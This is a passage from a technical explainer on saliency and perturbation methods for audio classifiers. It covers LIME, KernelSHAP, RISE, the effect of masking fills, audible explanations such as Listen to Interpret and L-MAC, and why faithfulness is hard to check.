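The opposite error occurs when the classifier needs several units together. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) applied occlusion to the spoken command "Turn up the bedroom heat", with words as the units. Removing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the correct location by 0.997, and removing "up" lowered the probability of the correct action by 0.545. For the action, the drops for the five words add up to 1.215, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1, so occlusion has counted some of the same effect more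 than once.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes several units at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for text and photographs. It draws random masks, records the scores and approximates them by a weighted sum,

$$h(z)\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i z_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $b$ is a constant. It chooses $b$ and the weights to make the following error as small as possible:

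$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(h(z)-b-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

$D(z)$ is the distance between the masked input and the original, so masks that remove less of the sound count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of units with a nonzero weight to keep the explanation short enough to read.

The setting $\sigma$ controls how local the explanation is. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-Agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) uses 20 units, the cosine distance between masks and $\sigma=0.25$. With the formula above, a mask that keeps 19 units has a weight of 0.99, one that keeps 10 has about 0.25, and one that keeps 2 has less than 0.001. The map therefore describes how the classifier responds when most of the sound remains.

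A weighted sum may fit the scores badly. LIME users can check the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the sum accounts for. Bolaños and colleagues replaced the sum with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can capture interactions between units. They judged each map by whether its high values coincided with the target sound. The random forest did best on all five data sets, which suggests that interactions between moments in a clip are common.

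LIME can find only causes that correspond to the units it masks. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", where no patch of the picture can explain the label. Reverberation poses the same problem in sound. To address this, Pastor and colleagues change a property of the whole recording, such as pitch, speed or reverberation, and measure the effect on the score. This gives one number per property instead of a map.

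### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with every unit removed and put them back one at a time. Each unit gets credit for the change in score when it returns. That change depends on which units are already back, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) writes this as

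$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{r}\big[h(B_i^r\cup\{i\})-h(B_i^r)\big],$$

where $B_i^r$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in order $r$.

Suppose we cut the roadside clip into two units, A with the bark and B without it, and replace masked units with silence. The probability of "dog" is 0.9 with both units, 0.8 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.2 with neither. Restoring A first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and restoring it after B raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9. The increase is 0.6 in both cases, so A's value is 0.6. B adds 0.1 in either order, so its value is 0.1. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference in probability between the full clip and complete silence.

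In the example with two interchangeable harmonics, whichever is unmasked first gets the full credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients also gave each harmonic ½.

The exact calculation needs the score for every mask. Two units have 4 masks, but 24 units have nearly 17 million. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) therefore introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting LIME's weighted sum to a sample of masks. It replaces LIME's weighting with one that depends only on the number $k$ of units kept, which *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives as

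$$\pi(z)\propto\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With ten units, a mask that keeps one or nine counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. The weight is infinite for $k=0$ and $k=M$, so the fitted sum must exactly match the scores of the fully filled sound and the original, respectively. Bolaños and colleagues found that the condition at $k=0$ made their maps much worse, so they dropped it. Their version no longer guarantees Shapley values, but the improvement suggests that the score of a completely filled clip is a poor reference point for an explanation.

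### RISE

*RISE* (2018) fits no formula. It draws random masks on a coarse grid, enlarges them to the size of the picture with soft edges, shifts them randomly and averages the scores. Ignoring the soft edges, the value of a unit is the mean score over all masks that keep it:

$$S_i=\mathbb{E}\big[h(z)\mid z_i=1\big].$$

In the two-unit example, with all four masks equally likely, A's value is the mean of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85, and B's is the mean of 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.6. A third unit with no effect would get 0.55, the mean of all four scores. RISE values can therefore rank units, but they do not measure how much each one adds.

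Mehrpanah and colleagues treat RISE and occlusion as one method with different ways of drawing masks. RISE uses a separate random draw for each cell to determine whether to mask it, while occlusion masks a single cell. They also show that, up to a constant, the scores from such masks amount to a scaled difference quotient, which is a gradient measured over a large step. The large step partly solves the saturation problem, since removing a whole bark can change a score that a small change in loudness would not.

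### Rectangles, sources, words and single frequencies

LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, which tend to follow the edges of objects. Sound has no such obvious unit. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) adapts LIME to audio as SoundLIME, which can divide a sound into slices of time, bands of frequency, or rectangles limited in both.

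They tried the time slices on programs that detect singing. A decision tree with 71.4 per cent accuracy correctly reported singing in two one-second excerpts in which somebody sang for only 0.4 seconds. In each excerpt, two of the three slices with the largest weights contained only instruments. For a random forest, one of the top three slices contained only instruments in the first excerpt, and none did in the second. Two excerpts are a small sample, but they gave good reason to doubt that the tree was relying on the singing.

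In one experiment with a neural network, researchers divided the spectrogram of each 1.6-second excerpt into 24 rectangles and compared the three most important ones with a thresholded gradient map. Over 1,349 excerpts, the three rectangles contained an average of 46.5 per cent of the bins that the gradient map marked. This is well above chance, since the rectangles cover only about an eighth of the area, but the agreement ranged from under 10 per cent for some excerpts to 100 per cent for others.

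A rectangle can contain several sounds and only part of each. One around 600 Hz during the bark also contains the traffic at that frequency, and the bark's other harmonics lie in other rectangles. *audioLIME* (2020) therefore uses separated sources as units. A source-separation program splits a piece of music into tracks such as vocals and drums, and LIME switches these tracks on and off. People can also listen to the resulting explanation. A longer paper on the method, *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), justifies this choice by pointing out that sounds mix instead of hiding one another, so one bin can belong to several units.

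Every song is split into the same tracks, so one can also count how often a classifier relies on the drums, for example, across a whole collection. However, the map depends on how well the program separates the tracks. If the program leaves traces of the voice in the drum track, the map will show the voice's effect as coming from the drums. Separation also helps little with recordings of a single source, such as one person speaking.

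For speech, words are a natural unit to mask. When no transcript exists, Pastor and colleagues use a speech-recognition program to find the start and end of each word. They consider phonemes too fine for tasks that depend on meaning, but useful for explaining speech recognition. Masking a word masks all the sound in that time slice, so this method cannot separate the word from the noise behind it.

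The smallest units belong to FreqReX, a program by Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*. It takes one Fourier transform of a whole recording, which gives about 240,000 frequencies for 30 seconds of music, and looks for three sets of them:

- A sufficient set gives the original class when played alone, and no smaller part of it does.
- A necessary set is also sufficient, and removing it from the recording changes the class.
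- A complete set meets both conditions and reproduces the original score as well.

To find these sets, FreqReX runs the classifier on different combinations of large groups of frequencies and splits up the groups that matter. It uses the results to estimate each frequency's responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. For example, a frequency that needs at least three others to produce the class has a responsibility of ¼. FreqReX then adds frequencies in order of responsibility until the class appears and stays. This method makes the search feasible but doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

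Kelly and Chockler tested five music-genre classifiers. For classical music, the sufficient sets contained between 0.11 and 2.22 per cent of the frequencies on average, depending on the classifier. For rock, the range was 10.5 to 40.4 per cent. The lowest figure, 0.11 per cent, amounts to about 260 steady tones, since each frequency in such a transform lasts for the whole recording. When Kelly and Chockler added together the sufficient sets of 99 classical pieces, three of the five classifiers still labelled the result classical, although it did not sound like music. Such sounds show what a classifier will assign to a genre, but they are so unlike its training data that they may reveal little about how it classifies an ordinary recording.

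Kelly and Chockler argue that audio has an advantage over images for masking, because a program that removes a pixel must choose a colour to replace it, but it can leave out a frequency without replacing it. They call this absence a natural "neutral" value.

### Every removed bin needs a fill

A classifier needs a complete grid of numbers, so a program that removes a bin must replace it with another value. That value can be silence, but a classifier may respond to silence as it does to any other sound. Filling the gaps with noise changes two of the four scores in the two-unit example. The score rises from 0.3 to 0.6 with only B present and from 0.2 to 0.4 with neither unit present, perhaps because this classifier responds to bursts of noise as it does to barking. The score stays at 0.9 with both units present and at 0.8 with only A. As a result, the Shapley value of A falls from 0.6 to 0.35,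 and that of B rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

| Method | A, silence | B, silence | A, noise | B, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The recording and the classifier are the same in all four columns. A's Shapley value is six times B's when the masked parts are replaced with silence, and a little over twice B's when they are replaced with noise. Each ratio is correct for the replacement used, just as an integrated gradients result is correct for its baseline.

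Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, measured how much it matters what replaces the masked parts. They applied SoundLIME to a neural network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts, dividing each excerpt into ten time slices or ten frequency bands. They compared five fills: zero, the lowest value in the data set, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, and random noise.

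LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same excerpt can produce different maps. To rule out this source of disagreement first, the researchers ran SoundLIME five times per excerpt and counted how many different units appeared among the top three. The results became reasonably repeatable only from about 50,000 masks, and they used 70,000. An excerpt divided into ten units has only 1,024 possible masks, so with a fixed fill, running each mask once would have removed the randomness with far less computation. Even with 70,000 masks, filling the masked parts with the lowest value in the data set gave unrepeatable maps in most settings, so they left that fill out of the larger experiments.

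The maps depended strongly on the fill. For seven of the eight excerpts examined in detail, no unit was in the top three for all five fills. In one excerpt that the detector rated 91.5 per cent likely to contain singing, the top slices were 1, 4 and 3 with zeros but 5, 7 and 8 with the average. The maps also differed across 1,800 excerpts, where those made with the average were the closest to those made with zeros, while those made with noise often had no top unit in common with the zero-filled maps. The detector takes normalised spectrograms, on which zero probably means an average level, not silence, which would explain why zeros and the average gave the closest maps.

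To choose between fills, Mishra and colleagues built excerpts with singing in three of the ten slices and only instruments in the other seven. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the detector reported singing, and checked whether SoundLIME's top three slices were the ones with singing.

| Fill | All three slices correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
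| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |

Three slices picked at random would all be correct in 0.8 per cent of cases, and at least two would be correct in 18 per cent, so the maps carry some information whichever fill is used. Filling with the average worked best on this detector. But the detector is meant to detect singing at the centre of the excerpt, so a sung slice at the edge may have had little effect on its output. A map that left out such a slice would then be counted as wrong even though it correctly showed what affected the detector.

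Results from other experiments are mixed. Praher and colleagues mainly tested LIME on planted causes, but they also worked with a singing detector. They report that zero, minimum and average fills gave similar results, but they provide no figures. Their units were 20 rectangles, each much smaller than a full-height slice, and they did not test noise as a fill. Mishra and colleagues found large differences between individual maps, which similar average results could hide.

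Bolaños and colleagues compared zeros with noise as fills for the masked parts. Noise gave better maps for a network that counted drum hits, while zeros gave better maps for AST on speech, music and dog sounds. They suspect that the best fill depends on the classifier. If so, researchers need to test a fill from another paper before relying on it.

### What a network makes of a fully masked clip

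García-Peguinho and colleagues examined the fills that replace masked parts of a sound. They used 1,100 AudioSet clips, 50 from each of 22 classes, and three classifiers: AST and two versions of a PANNs network. AST and one PANNs version, but not the other, had been trained with SpecAugment, which sets random stripes of the spectrogram to zero during training.

They applied three fills to the STFT before computing the log-mel spectrogram. The first was silence. The second gave each frequency its average magnitude over the clip, held constant. The third drew random magnitudes around that average. They first filled the entire clip, leaving nothing of the original, and noted the class with the highest probability. This table gives the most frequent top class, its mean probability and the number of clips:

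| Fill | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence, 0.61 (all) | Silence, 0.33 (all) | Music, 0.19 (all) |
| Average | Mains hum, 0.69 (857) | Buzzer, 0.22 (273) | Sine wave, 0.51 (295) |
| Noise | White noise, 0.47 (969) | White noise, 0.34 (618) | Static, 0.23 (348) |

Most of these answers are reasonable, because holding every frequency at a constant strength produces a steady hum and random magnitudes produce hiss. The fill also keeps some of the clip's character. For example, AST usually labelled averaged clips of frying food "mains hum", but averaged clips of owls "sine wave". García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that none of the fills is neutral.

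Their standard for neutrality is a probability of 0.5 for every class. That seems too strict, because a network without any information about a clip should give a rare sound a probability far below 0.5. Still, a confident "mains hum" fails any sensible standard. And for one of the three networks, even silence counted as music, which speaks against the idea that leaving frequencies out is neutral in audio. (David Kelly is an author of both papers.)

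### On-axis and off-axis changes

García-Peguinho and colleagues then masked parts of each clip. For each clip, they divided the grid into 25 blocks, kept each block with probability ½, and redrew the block boundaries 300 times, which gave 9,600 masks. They recorded the logits of all 527 classes for every mask, while LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE record only one class's score.

The 527 logits form a point in a space with 527 dimensions. Let $\mathbf{v}_0$ be the point for the fully filled clip and $\mathbf{v}_1$ the point for the original. The line from one to the other is the axis, $\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_0$. A partly masked clip with logits $\mathbf{v}$ has moved away from $\mathbf{v}_0$ by

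$$\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_0=\tau\,\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{v}_\perp,\qquad \tau=\frac{(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_0)\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}.$$

The on-axis part, $\tau\mathbf{d}$, is progress towards the original output, and the off-axis part, $\mathbf{v}_\perp$, is at right angles to it. Suppose restoring the whole clip raises the logit for "dog" by 4 and leaves "siren" unchanged, but restoring half of it raises both by 2. The output for the half-restored clip is then halfway along the axis, with an off-axis part of length 2. The total change has length $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.83$, so the off-axis fraction is 0.71. Recording only the logit for "dog" would miss the rise in "siren".

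The average off-axis fraction ranged from 0.41 to 0.53 for AST and from 0.67 to 0.77 for the PANNs networks, depending on the fill. The off-axis and on-axis parts are at right angles, so the squares of their fractions sum to 1, and an off-axis fraction of 0.77 leaves an on-axis fraction of 0.64.

Some of this would occur even if the fill had no effect. Suppose the fill has none and the classifier is perfectly additive, so that the bark raises only "dog" by 4 and the traffic raises only "traffic" by 4. The axis then points equally towards both classes. A mask that keeps just the bark raises only "dog", and the off-axis fraction is again 0.71, although nothing has gone wrong. Most recordings contain more than one sound, so some of the 41 to 77 per cent must be harmless in this way.

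Two other results are better evidence that the fill interferes. One comes from the two PANNs networks, which differ only in whether they were trained with SpecAugment, which zeroes stripes of the spectrogram. This training greatly reduced the off-axis change for heavily masked clips when the fill was silence, but hardly affected the results for the other two fills. The sounds in the clips were the same, so the difference must come from how the networks respond to silence.

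Explanation methods use the logit of the correct class. If units contributed independently, keeping 2.5 per cent of the cells should on average move this logit about 2.5 per cent of the way from its value for the fully filled clip to its value for the original. For AST, it moved 52 per cent of the way with noise as the fill and 36 per cent with the average. With noise, it rose above its value for the original clip when masks kept more than three-quarters of the cells. A weighted sum of units cannot reproduce this relationship between the logit and the share of cells kept.

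The effect on a map depends on which masks the method relies on. LIME gives the most weight to masks that remove little, which cause the smallest off-axis change in AST. KernelSHAP gives the least weight to masks that keep about half of the clip, which cause the largest off-axis change in PANNs. RISE treats all masks alike, and when it keeps each cell with probability ½, most of its masks keep about half of the clip. García-Peguinho and colleagues therefore expect LIME to suit AST, KernelSHAP to suit PANNs, and RISE to be the most affected by off-axis change.

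They inferred this from the weights and did not compute any maps. They had decided against ranking fills by faithfulness because faithfulness scores favour whichever fill the test uses. In arguing for KernelSHAP, they also leave out its dependence on the fully filled clip, the only input that is all fill. Bolaños and colleagues improved their maps by removing that dependence.

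## How can an explanation be made audible?

Most people cannot read a spectrogram but can recognise a sound such as a bark, so some researchers turn a saliency map into a recording that contains only the marked parts of the clip. Schuller and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that pictures work well in papers and on screens, but that an audible explanation of a sound is more intuitive, especially for non-experts. Most explanation methods for audio still output pictures or numbers, according to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*.

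audioLIME produces sound with the least effort, because a program can simply play the separated tracks with the largest weights. This works only if we know in advance which sources a recording contains and have a program that separates them. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, could not use audioLIME on environmental sounds for this reason.

### From a mel map to a waveform

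A saliency map on the log-mel grid of the roadside clip has 64 weights per frame. The weights can filter the grid by turning marked bands up and unmarked bands down, but the result cannot be played because it lacks the separate Fourier magnitudes and the phases. A program can estimate a linear spectrogram from the bands and take the phases from the original recording. However, each weight applies to its whole band, so if a whistle in the top band mattered, the listener also hears the hiss around it.

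Parekh and colleagues tried this on a rooster's crow mixed with white noise. The map was brightest at the frequencies of the crow, but the resulting waveform still contained considerable noise. They say the noise remained because the method had enlarged the map from a coarse inner layer, which made it smooth, and because the mel bands had already merged neighbouring frequencies.

Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) report better results in *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*. They built frequency-selective filters from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, and say that people can interpret the filtered recordings by ear. Their classifier recognises scenes, such as a park or a street. Because a scene consists largely of background sound, leftover background may do less harm there than in a recording of a rooster.

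Methods designed for listening usually put the mask on the linear spectrogram, even if the classifier receives mel bands. Write $M(k,n)$ for the mask value of frequency $k$ in frame $n$, and $\varphi(k,n)$ for the phase of the original recording in that bin. The audible explanation is

$$\hat{x}=\text{ISTFT}\big(M(k,n)\,|X(k,n)|\,e^{i\varphi(k,n)}\big),$$

where ISTFT is the inverse short-time Fourier transform, which converts each frame back into samples and adds the overlapping frames together. A mask of 1 everywhere returns the original recording, and a mask of 0 everywhere returns silence.

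The reused phases come from the mixture, so they can differ from those of the sound we want to hear. Suppose that in one bin the bark and the traffic both have magnitude 1, and their phases are 0 and 90 degrees. The mixture has magnitude 1.41 and phase 45 degrees. A mask value of 0.71 restores the bark's magnitude, but the phase is still 45 degrees off, so the mask only reduces the error from 1 to 0.77. If the traffic had magnitude 0.1, the phase would be off by only 6 degrees and the error would be about 0.1. Reusing the phase therefore works well where one source dominates a bin and badly where two are equally strong. Parekh and colleagues suggest that an algorithm for estimating phases might do better.

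The overlap between frames causes another, smaller discrepancy. With the settings used for the roadside clip, each sample lies in about three frames. If the mask removes a frequency from one frame but keeps it in the next, a new spectrogram of $\hat{x}$ will show some energy in bins that the mask had emptied. To check what a listener hears, one should therefore run the classifier on the finished waveform as well as the masked spectrogram.

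### Listen to Interpret

Listen to Interpret assembles its extracts from a fixed dictionary of sound components. Parekh and colleagues obtain the dictionary by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a spectrogram $V$ by the product of two smaller grids without negative entries:

$$V\approx WH.$$

Each column of $W$ is the spectrum of one component, and the matching row of $H$ gives its activation, the strength with which it sounds in each frame. For example, take a spectrogram with three frequencies, a bark with the spectrum (2, 1, 0) and traffic with the spectrum (0, 1, 3). A frame that contains both at activation 1 is (2, 2, 3). The bark supplies all of the first frequency, half of the second and none of the third, so the mask (1, 0.5, 0) extracts it. In general, the part of $V$ that belongs to component $j$ is

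$$V_j=\frac{w_j h_j}{WH}\odot V,$$

where $w_j$ is the component's column, $h_j$ its row, and the division and the multiplication $\odot$ go bin by bin.

Here $V$ is $\log(1+|X|)$, which Parekh and colleagues chose because it is closer to perceived loudness. The shares therefore divide this logarithm rather than the magnitude itself. If a bin has magnitude 99 and a component supplies half of $V$, the component's magnitude is $\sqrt{100}-1=9$ rather than 49.5. So bins that several sounds share become much quieter in the extract, which probably makes it sound cleaner.

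For ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes of environmental sound, the dictionary has 100 components. Once it is complete, Parekh and colleagues train a second network, the interpreter, while the classifier stays fixed. The interpreter takes the outputs of the classifier's last three convolutional blocks and predicts $H$, the activations of the components in the clip. It then averages each row of $H$ over time, giving some frames more weight than others, to get one number $z_j$ per component. From these numbers, a linear layer with weights $\theta_{c,j}$ has to reproduce the classifier's output for each class $c$. Training minimises

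$$L_{\text{fid}}+\alpha\,\|V-WH\|^2+\beta\,\|H\|_1.$$

$L_{\text{fid}}$ is a cross-entropy that grows as the interpreter's output departs from the classifier's. The second term requires the activations to rebuild the actual sound, and the third, the sum of all activations, favours using few components. In one run, the interpreter's top class matched the classifier's on 65.5 per cent of clips when it used the hidden layers from all three blocks, but on only 34.5 per cent when it received the spectrogram instead.

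To explain class $c$, the method computes each component's relevance,

$$r_j=\frac{z_j\,\theta_{c,j}}{\max_l |z_l\,\theta_{c,l}|},$$

and keeps the components above a threshold. If three components contribute 2, 0.6 and −1, their relevances are 1, 0.3 and −0.5. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the first two, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first. The program adds up the selected parts $V_j$, converts the sum back to magnitudes, attaches the input's phases and inverts the transform.

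The extract directly explains only the interpreter, which imitates the classifier. Over five test sets, the two agreed on the top class for 65.7 per cent of ESC-50 clips. For the other third, the interpreter that produced the extract favoured a different class from the classifier. Parekh and colleagues also removed the selected components from the clip and ran the classifier on the new waveform. With a threshold of 0.1, the probability of the class fell by a median of 0.113, while removing the same number of random components lowered it by less than 0.0001. The selected components therefore contain evidence that the classifier uses, but a fall of 0.113 would leave a confident prediction largely intact.

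The dictionary also limits what a user can hear. For a set of noisy street recordings from New York, a dictionary learned in the ordinary way contained many components of background noise, which made the extracts hard to understand. Parekh and colleagues therefore learned ten noise components from clips without any labelled sound, held them fixed while learning ten components for each of eight classes, and built the dictionary from only the 80 class components. This removes much of the noise from the extract, though not all, whether or not the classifier relied on it. If a classifier had learned to recognise engines by the street noise around them, a user might not be able to tell from the extract.

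The classifier mislabelled a clip of a crying baby as "car horn", and the audio extracted to explain the label did sound like a car horn. A horn-like part of the cry may well have caused the mistake, as a listener would conclude, but some of the resemblance could come from the dictionary. The weights $\theta_{c,j}$ are the same for every clip, so an explanation of "car horn" always favours the same components.

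In *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023) train the classifier and the interpreter together and use the interpreter's output as the final prediction, so the interpreter no longer stands in for a separate classifier. The product $z_j\theta_{c,j}$ is then the exact amount that component $j$ adds to the logit. However, the activations still come from deep layers that combine information from many bins, so the component a user hears may not be the sound that activated it. This version also requires training a new classifier, so it cannot explain one already in use.

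### L-MAC

Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers (L-MAC) needs no dictionary. Paissan and colleagues train a decoder, a network that enlarges the outputs of the classifier's four deepest layers step by step into a mask for the linear spectrogram. The classifier, a CNN14, stays fixed. During training, the program multiplies the linear spectrogram by the mask, converts the result to mel bands and gives it to the classifier, so the method works for any features computable from a linear spectrogram. Once trained, the decoder can explain a new clip in one forward pass.

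The decoder's training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,L\big(f(M\odot X),y\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,L\big(f((1-M)\odot X),y\big)+\lambda_s\,\|M\|_1,$$

where $X$ now stands for the magnitudes, $y$ is the class that the classifier chose for the whole clip, and $L$ is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability of $y$. The first term is small when the kept part alone gives that class a high probability. The second rewards masks that leave little evidence for the class in the removed part. Using the classifier's own choice as $y$, and not the correct label, means that the decoder also learns to explain mistakes.

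The second term appears to favour large masks, as the first does, although Paissan and colleagues describe it as favouring small ones. Suppose a mask keeps only the bark, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the kept part and 0.1 for the removed part. With both weights at 1, the first two terms come to 0.11 − 2.30 = −2.19. If the mask keeps everything, the removed part is silence, for which a classifier of 50 classes might give "dog" a probability of 0.02. If the whole clip also scores 0.9, the total is 0.11 − 3.91 = −3.80, which is lower and therefore better. The sparsity term, $\lambda_s$ times the sum of the mask values, is what penalises the full mask, so the length and richness of the extract depend on the researcher's choice of $\lambda_s$.

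The audible extract also contains more detail than the classifier can have used, since CNN14 receives only mel bands. The decoder and the sparsity term determine which frequencies within a band are kept. For the same total power, the sparsity penalty is smaller for a few loud frequencies than for many quiet ones, which would favour clear tones over hiss. A thin whistle in the extract is therefore not evidence that the classifier detected a whistle.

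After the initial training, a fine-tuning stage can improve the sound. It adds the term

$$\lambda_g\,\|M\odot X-X\|,$$

which pulls the masked spectrogram towards a target. Without added noise, the target is the recording itself. When the training clips contain added noise, the target is the clean recording from before the noise was mixed in. Paissan and colleagues apply this term only to clips whose initial mask already closely resembles the target, so that the term does not drag the others away from the classifier's evidence. Even so, fine-tuning trains the decoder to reproduce a complete, clean sound, which is the aim of source separation and not of explanation.

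L-MAC scored far higher than gradient methods on most faithfulness tests, but several of those tests measure nearly the same quantities as L-MAC's training loss.

### Explaining a match between sound and text

L-MAC's decoder explains predictions from a fixed list of classes. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), a model that matches sound with text. CLAP turns a clip into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and their dot product measures how well the two match. To classify a clip, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "this is the sound of cat", and takes the best match, so the classes can change from one query to the next.

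The decoder of this extension, LMAC-ZS, receives the prompt along with the classifier's inner layers. Write $t_i$ for the numbers of prompt $i$, $a(X_j)$ for those of clip $j$, and $M_{ij}$ for the mask the decoder produces for the pair. The main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i,j}\big|\,t_i\cdot a(X_j)-t_i\cdot a(M_{ij}\odot X_j)\,\big|+\lambda_1\|M_{ij}\|_1.$$

L-MAC raises the score of the kept part, whereas this loss only preserves the full clip's similarity. The sum includes mismatched pairs, for which the mask can be empty. Suppose a cat recording has a similarity of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.05 to "glass breaking", while silence has a similarity of 0.04 to both. An empty mask would change the similarity by 0.56 for "cat" but by only 0.01 for "glass breaking", and it would incur no sparsity penalty.

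In a similar example, LMAC-ZS returned an almost empty mask for "glass breaking", while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, marked the same region for both prompts. Across many pairs, LMAC-ZS masks were small when the similarity was low, but the size of Grad-CAM++ masks had no visible relation to similarity. A user who asks LMAC-ZS about a sound that the clip doesn't contain can therefore hear near silence.

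A further term in the loss makes the masks differ more for prompts with more distant meanings. This helps to separate the maps for two prompts, but some of the difference then comes from the wording rather than from what CLAP detected in the clip. For the audible version, which uses masks on the linear spectrogram, Paissan and colleagues used recordings with 16,000 samples a second instead of the 44,100 used in CLAP's training, and accuracy on ESC-50 fell from 80.7 to 78.9 per cent.

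### What listeners rate

In the journal version of *AudioMNIST*, Becker and colleagues turned relevance maps into sound and reported a user study in which people interpreted the audible maps better than the visual ones. This supports making explanations audible, though the recordings were short and quiet, each had one speaker, and most people have far more practice with speech than with other sounds.

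In the Listen to Interpret study, fifteen people compared the method's extracts with SoundLIME's on the New York street recordings. Each person rated extracts from ten clips, on a scale from 0 to 100, by how well they matched the part of the clip associated with a given class. Participants preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals, and SoundLIME for machinery impacts, with no clear preference for the other classes. The researchers used only clips in which the predicted class was correct and audible, so the study did not test whether extracts help people notice the classifier's mistakes.

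Paissan and colleagues also recruited fifteen listeners for L-MAC. They asked the same question, showed the predicted class and told the listeners to consider audio quality too. Four of the nine clips came from the Listen to Interpret website, along with its published extracts. The other five were new mixtures of two sounds.

| Method | Four published clips | Five new mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to Interpret | 55.1 | 50.8 |
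| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned with stricter selection of clips | 63.7 | 67.2 |

Plain L-MAC leads by only four points on the published clips, a small margin for a test with fifteen people and four recordings. The two methods presumably explained different classifiers on those clips, since the published extracts were made with Parekh and colleagues' own network. The lead is much larger on the new mixtures, for which Paissan and colleagues appear to have used their own adaptation of Listen to Interpret.

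The listeners weren't asked about the classifier's evidence and had no way of knowing it. They heard a mixture, read the word "dog" and judged whether the extract was a good recording of the dog. A source-separation program without access to the classifier could do very well on this test. If the classifier had recognised the dog by the birdsong in the background, a faithful extract would play birdsong and get a low rating. A faithful extract could also lose points for containing only part of the dog's sound. As Parekh and colleagues note, a classifier may rely on only a salient part of a sound, such as the onset of a bark, while listeners would probably prefer the whole bark.

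Fine-tuning can raise ratings while lowering faithfulness. On the new mixtures, it raised the average rating from 64.0 to 66.7. In a larger test on mixtures of the same kind, the classifier gave the class a higher probability from the kept part alone than from the full clip for 60.6 per cent of clips before fine-tuning and 37.6 per cent after. With stricter selection, this share was 45.9 per cent and the average rating was 67.2, the highest of all.

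## Why is it hard to check an explanation of a sound?

The listeners who rated L-MAC's extracts could not tell whether the classifier had used the sounds they heard, because nobody knows what a classifier uses. A training set labels the roadside clip "dog" without marking which of its 64,064 bins justify the label, and even if those bins were marked, the network might have learned to rely on others. There is therefore no correct map to compare a saliency map with. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes faithfulness as how well an explanation captures the way the model reaches its decisions. It also reports that papers use one term for several quantities and several terms for one quantity, so a claim that a map is faithful means little unless the reader knows the formula used to measure faithfulness.

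*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of image methods, points out that a map can look sharp and still be unfaithful to the model, and that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut people don't want the model to take. Maps of sound are harder to check because most people cannot read a spectrogram, so they are unlikely to notice when a map marks a squeaking brake instead of the dog. Some meaningful properties, such as a percussive attack or a bright timbre, are even harder to recognise. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, a viewer may not be able to tell from a highlighted region that a neuron responds to one of them.

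### Medical students and spectrograms of the heart

Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diagrammatization* that a saliency map drawn over a spectrogram is a poor explanation even for clinicians who are experts in heart sounds, because they are not trained to read spectrograms. They studied the diagnosis of heart murmurs, the noises that a faulty valve makes between or after the two normal heart sounds. Doctors learn to recognise murmurs by how their loudness changes, and they draw these changes as simple shapes. A narrowed aortic valve, for example, produces a murmur that swells and fades, which they draw as a diamond.

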